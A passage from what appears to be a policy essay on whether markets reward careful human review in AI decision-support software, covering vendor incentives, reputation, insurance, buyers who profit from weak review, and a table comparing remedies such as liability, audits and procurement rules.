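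The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by including an outside check. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method. The companies plan to develop standards together, and those standards may later become law.

### What this means for vendors of decision support

Anthropic's main argument for dropping its pledge doesn't apply to most decision support. A pause by one AI company may achieve little if another company releases an equally dangerous model the next month. But a claimant benefits when an officer reads their bank statement, whatever other vendors do. A vendor that cuts review from five minutes to one can therefore claim only that careful review had become too expensive to sell, not that it had become pointless.

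The distinction may also help to explain why Anthropic dropped one promise and kept another in the same week. Two days after the new policy took effect, it refused to give up its limits on military use of Claude, at great cost. Keeping those limits didn't depend on whether other companies had similar ones. (The Pentagon could still buy elsewhere, so the effect on the world did depend on rivals to some extent.)

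Buyers of decision support also have tools that the public lacks with frontier companies. An insurer can specify reviewers' caseloads in the contract, demand the logs and leave if the vendor breaks its promise. But changes at a vendor can be harder to notice. Many people noticed when Anthropic changed its policy because the company published both versions, while a claims vendor could double its reviewers' caseloads without changing its website. The record of frontier companies is therefore a reason to ask any vendor what would make it withdraw its promise and whether it would tell its customers, but it isn't evidence that decision-support vendors have cut their reviews.

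### What rewards an honest vendor

Competition can also raise standards. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed in all. Anthropic says its policy also made it develop stronger safeguards. A decision-support vendor that published its reviewers' detection rate might embarrass its rivals into publishing theirs.

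Reputation can deter cheating more than the earlier penalty calculation suggests. Suppose the hasty vendor has 50 customers, each with 100,000 cases a year, and cheats all of them. It saves about $24 million a year. If each customer independently has a 5% chance of finding out, the chance that at least one does is 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If that customer tells the others, cheating becomes unprofitable once the vendor stands to lose about $26 million in business, or about $520,000 per customer, compared with $9.7 million when a single customer had to catch it.

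All of this depends on the customer telling the others. If the customer's licence forbids publishing test results, or a settlement requires silence, the vendor loses one customer and keeps 49. A buyer that strikes out a confidentiality clause therefore helps other buyers too, but it may not think the effort worthwhile because they share the benefit. The customers' chances of detecting a broken promise may also not be independent, since they could all believe the same misleading log.

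Large buyers can test reviewers themselves, and small buyers may benefit if the vendor improves the product for everyone. But a large buyer may get its own team of careful reviewers while everyone else gets ten-second reviews. A clinic that relies on a famous hospital's choice of vendor should ask whether both would get the same reviewers and caseloads.

Insurance could turn a rare penalty into a yearly cost. If the hasty vendor had a 5% yearly chance of owing $9.7 million in damages, an insurer would have to charge it about $483,000 a year more than the careful vendor, which would wipe out the saving. Insurance would also compensate victims if the vendor had no money. But if the insurer can't tell the vendors apart, it will charge both the same, and the careful vendor will pay for the hasty one's risk. And if victims rarely sue, the insurer will have little liability to charge for.

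### When the buyer prefers weak review

So far, the buyer has wanted careful review and struggled to recognise it. Some buyers may be better off without it.

Suppose a health insurer's software recommends 100,000 denials a year and 10% of them are wrong. Careful reviewers would correct 80% of the mistakes, so the insurer would pay 8,000 more claims. At $500 each, those claims would cost it $4 million, much more than the $483,000 it would also pay for the reviewers' time. If the reviewers only glance at the cases and one in ten of those 8,000 patients later wins an appeal, the insurer still keeps $3.6 million.

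Nothing is hidden from the insurer in this example. If it knew exactly how each vendor worked and cared only about money, it would still choose the hasty one. Better information would then make matters worse by helping such insurers find the vendors that check least.

Insurers have other reasons to want correct decisions, including lawsuits, regulators, and employers who may choose another health plan. The figures are also invented, so they aren't evidence that any particular insurer wants weak review. But they show why "our customers would notice" is a poor answer when those customers would gain from weak review.

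Whether the market will reward careful review depends partly on which mistakes cost the buyer money and whether the buyer finds out about them. A hospital whose radiologist misses a bleed may face a dying patient and a lawsuit, so it has strong reasons to pay for careful review. A bank notices when a borrower doesn't repay, but not when it refuses someone who would have repaid, and that refusal loses it only the profit on one loan. A benefits office has a legal duty to pay what it owes, but it saves money on every wrongful refusal that nobody contests.

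The same buyer may want careful review of some decisions and not of others. A bank could have its best staff check approvals and let a trainee click through the refusals. A single detection rate for all decisions would hide this, so vendors and deployers should report separate detection rates for wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals.

### Which remedies change what

Remedies that inform the buyer help with the lemons problem, but they do little if the buyer gains from weak review.

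| Remedy | What it changes | Does it help if the buyer gains from weak review? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common legal minimum | Every vendor or deployer has to pay for some review | Yes, if someone enforces it | Companies may do the minimum and no more |
| Published test results | What buyers and the public know | Only through public pressure | Vendors may choose flattering tests |
| Procurement conditions | Which vendors can win a contract | Only if someone other than the buyer sets them | They bind only that buyer's vendors |
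| Liability | What mistakes cost the company | Yes, if victims can prove their case | Most victims never find out |
| Insurance | When the company pays for its risk | Only as far as liability does | The insurer may be unable to judge the risk |
| Auditors the vendor does not choose | The chance that someone catches a false promise | Yes, if the buyer doesn't choose them either | A bad report needs consequences |

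A legal minimum would close the price gap only if auditors enforced it. The hasty vendor would also be required to spend $5 per case, but if nobody checked, it could still spend $0.17 and claim to comply. The careful vendor would then be paying to follow a rule that its rival ignores, and would be no better off than before. Auditors also need a legal minimum to measure vendors against. If audits raised the chance of catching a cheat to 50%, the necessary penalty would be about $970,000, close to what the FTC collected from Cox Media Group and the two smaller firms.

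Published results work best when they are simple and the vendor can't choose them. Erlei and colleagues cite research showing that visible hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and drew customers to the cleaner ones. But public report cards in healthcare also led providers to select patients by risk. A vendor judged on its detection rate might similarly turn away customers with difficult cases.

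Procurement conditions can take effect quickly, since a buyer can write them into its next contract without waiting for a legislature. They are most useful when whoever sets them doesn't profit from mistakes. A state that funds benefits through city offices, for example, could require every office to buy only software whose review passes a planted-error test. But the state may not insist on this requirement if it also wants to cut its spending on benefits.

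Liability is the only remedy in the table that can make a company pay for the harm itself. It works only if claimants can find out who reviewed their cases. Courts could help them by presuming that no proper review took place if the company can't produce a record of one.

The main objection to mandatory rules is that they protect large companies. NTIA cites a warning that compulsory certification would create a "regulatory moat" around established firms, and suggests that a rigorous voluntary scheme could encourage vendors to compete on trustworthiness. Large companies may also have more say in the rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes a White House meeting in August with major companies such as OpenAI, Google and Nvidia about regulating frontier models.

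The burden on small vendors depends on what the rule requires. Suppose a certificate costs $50,000 a year. A vendor with a million cases pays $0.05 per case, and one with 5,000 cases pays $10, which is twice the cost of the careful review. A rule that limits each reviewer's caseload is much fairer to small vendors, because five minutes of a reviewer's time costs about $5 at a company of any size. It also produces less paperwork than a rule that makes every vendor document its approach to human oversight. Audits have fixed costs, but a common fund like the one in Gujarat could pay for them and charge each vendor by the number of cases it handles.
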